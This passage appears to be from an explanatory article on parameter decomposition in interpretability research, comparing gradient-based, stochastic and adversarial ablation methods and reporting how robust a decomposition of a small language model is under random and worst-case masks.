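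The network that squares its inputs has five inputs, five outputs and four hidden layers of ten units. The method found five directions, each of which followed one input to its output. Even long moves along a single direction changed mainly the output associated with it, and moves along two directions at once interfered very little. The decomposition left 32% of the gradients unexplained, partly because the settings allowed less than one direction per input on average.

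Such moves differ from ablations because the learned directions have length 1 and do not add up to the trained weights. The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, so the experimenter chooses which way and how far to move. In a simpler network that compresses and reconstructs its inputs, a long enough move switched off a computation completely. Chrisman and colleagues say that switching off a computation this way is less straightforward when the loss has a more complicated shape.

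The researchers acknowledge that they rely on the "somewhat surprising" success of local gradients. They attribute it to large networks having many more weights than they need, which may make the region around the trained weights broad and regular. On this view, degeneracy helps local methods, which is plausible for free directions but much less so for directions in which the loss grows quartically. The researchers add that a future training method might pack mechanisms together more tightly and remove this advantage. They also tried one block of a small language model and one block of an image classifier, where 40% and 23% of the gradients, respectively, remained unexplained. Many of the parts in the language model were easy to interpret, but the researchers did not test long moves there.

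### Training on finite ablations

Parameter decomposition instead evaluates parameter components by the effect of removing them. Three methods of this kind appeared in 2025 and 2026.

| Method | How it decides which components an input needs | Ablations during training |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | gradients | all the other components, removed together |
| Stochastic | a trained network | random partial removals |
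| Adversarial | a trained network | random partial removals and the most damaging ones it can find |

All three compare the outputs before and after a change of realistic size, so higher-order terms affect the result. They also adjust the components until removing the unneeded ones does little harm. Low curvature predicts that an ablation will do little damage, whereas an importance of zero in the second and third methods should mean that the ablation has been tried, at least approximately, and had no effect on that input.

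Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the masks on the two redundant parts, so that the output is $1-(1-m_A)(1-m_B)$. When both masks are 1, both gradients are zero, so the attribution-based method gives each part a score of zero. If it drops both, the output falls to 0. Comparing the outputs reveals this error, but the scores don't indicate which part to restore.

In the stochastic method each mask is a random number between the part's importance and 1. With importances $g_A$ and $g_B$, the average loss is

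$$\tfrac19\,(1-g_A)^2(1-g_B)^2 .$$

If both importances are zero, the average loss is 1/9, and two draws in three give a loss above 0.01. Raising either importance to 1 removes the loss. The penalty on importance then pushes the other to zero, so the method should mark one part, chosen arbitrarily, as needed and the other as removable. An importance of zero thus means that a component can be removed as long as the network keeps the components marked as needed. The removable component may still do the same work as one of those.

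Random masks become less effective as redundancy grows. With ten redundant parts, all with an importance of zero, the average loss is 1/3¹⁰, or about 0.00002, even though removing all ten raises the loss to 1. A small penalty on importance would outweigh that average. The adversarial method helps by searching for the worst case. It changes the masks by gradient ascent, in the direction that most increases the loss, which here means lowering all ten until the output is gone. The search must not start with every mask at 1, because the gradient there is zero and the masks would never change.

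Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed the adversarial method, use the opposite case to show that a single joint ablation is not a strict enough test. Two components may cancel each other, so removing both changes nothing but removing either alone changes the output. A method that removes all the unneeded components together would classify both as unneeded, whereas testing every combination shows that both are needed.

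The same requirement rules out a decomposition that is just a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. Such a decomposition would have one component for each input in the data, and that component would reproduce the network's output on that input by itself. A final component would make them all sum to the network's weights. Keeping only the component for the current input would give a perfect output, but the decomposition fails if some of the other components also stay in place, because they interfere.

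Grouping the pieces can also change whether they count as needed. The method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and a later step can combine pieces that work together into larger components. If the two cancelling pieces form one component, it can be classed as unneeded because they are now removed together. If the two redundant parts form one component, it is needed, and random masks give an average loss of 1/5 when its importance is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues note that testing the pieces separately is stricter, because it covers every combination of the two masks instead of only the line where they are equal.

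### How robust the decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. About 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces they allowed for ended up in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

The original model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. Keeping all the pieces but dropping the small remainders gives a loss of 2.72. Random masks raise the loss to 2.84, which the original model reached after 27% of its training compute. Reducing every piece as far as its importance allows raises the loss to 2.99.

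These figures allow a rough check for higher-order growth. The full reduction adds 0.27 to the loss, and random masks, which make half the reduction on average, add 0.12, or 44% as much. If the loss were quadratic, random masks would do a quarter of the full damage if the pieces' effects all added up, and a third if they were unrelated. If the damage came from pairs of pieces that can substitute for each other, the share would be between a sixteenth and a ninth. The measured share is higher than any of these, which can happen when some effects cancel in the full reduction or when the loss levels off. The check is only approximate because it uses the training loss instead of the KL divergence, but typical combinations of ablations in this model show no sign of quartic growth.

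The researchers also looked for the worst combinations by searching for masks that raised the KL divergence. They used a single set of adjustments for a whole batch of 128 texts and stayed within the limits set by the importances.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing pieces the method had labelled unneeded made the model much worse than uniform guessing.

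Redundant parts could produce such a result, but so could a network whose outputs are linear in the masks. Suppose each of 10,000 unneeded pieces changes a single output by 0.001, half of them upward and half downward. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, for an average loss of about 0.0008. A search that removes only the 5,000 pieces that change the output in one direction changes it by 5, for a loss of 25. The quadratic prediction is exactly right in both cases. Testing whether higher-order terms were responsible in the language model would require calculating the quadratic prediction for the damaging masks and comparing it with the measured divergence.

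Bushnaq and colleagues want their decomposition to be more robust but do not aim for complete robustness. An adversary can exploit the weak interference between thousands of pieces that play no real part in an output, and requiring robustness to such attacks could rule out decompositions that people would consider correct. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might want to perform.
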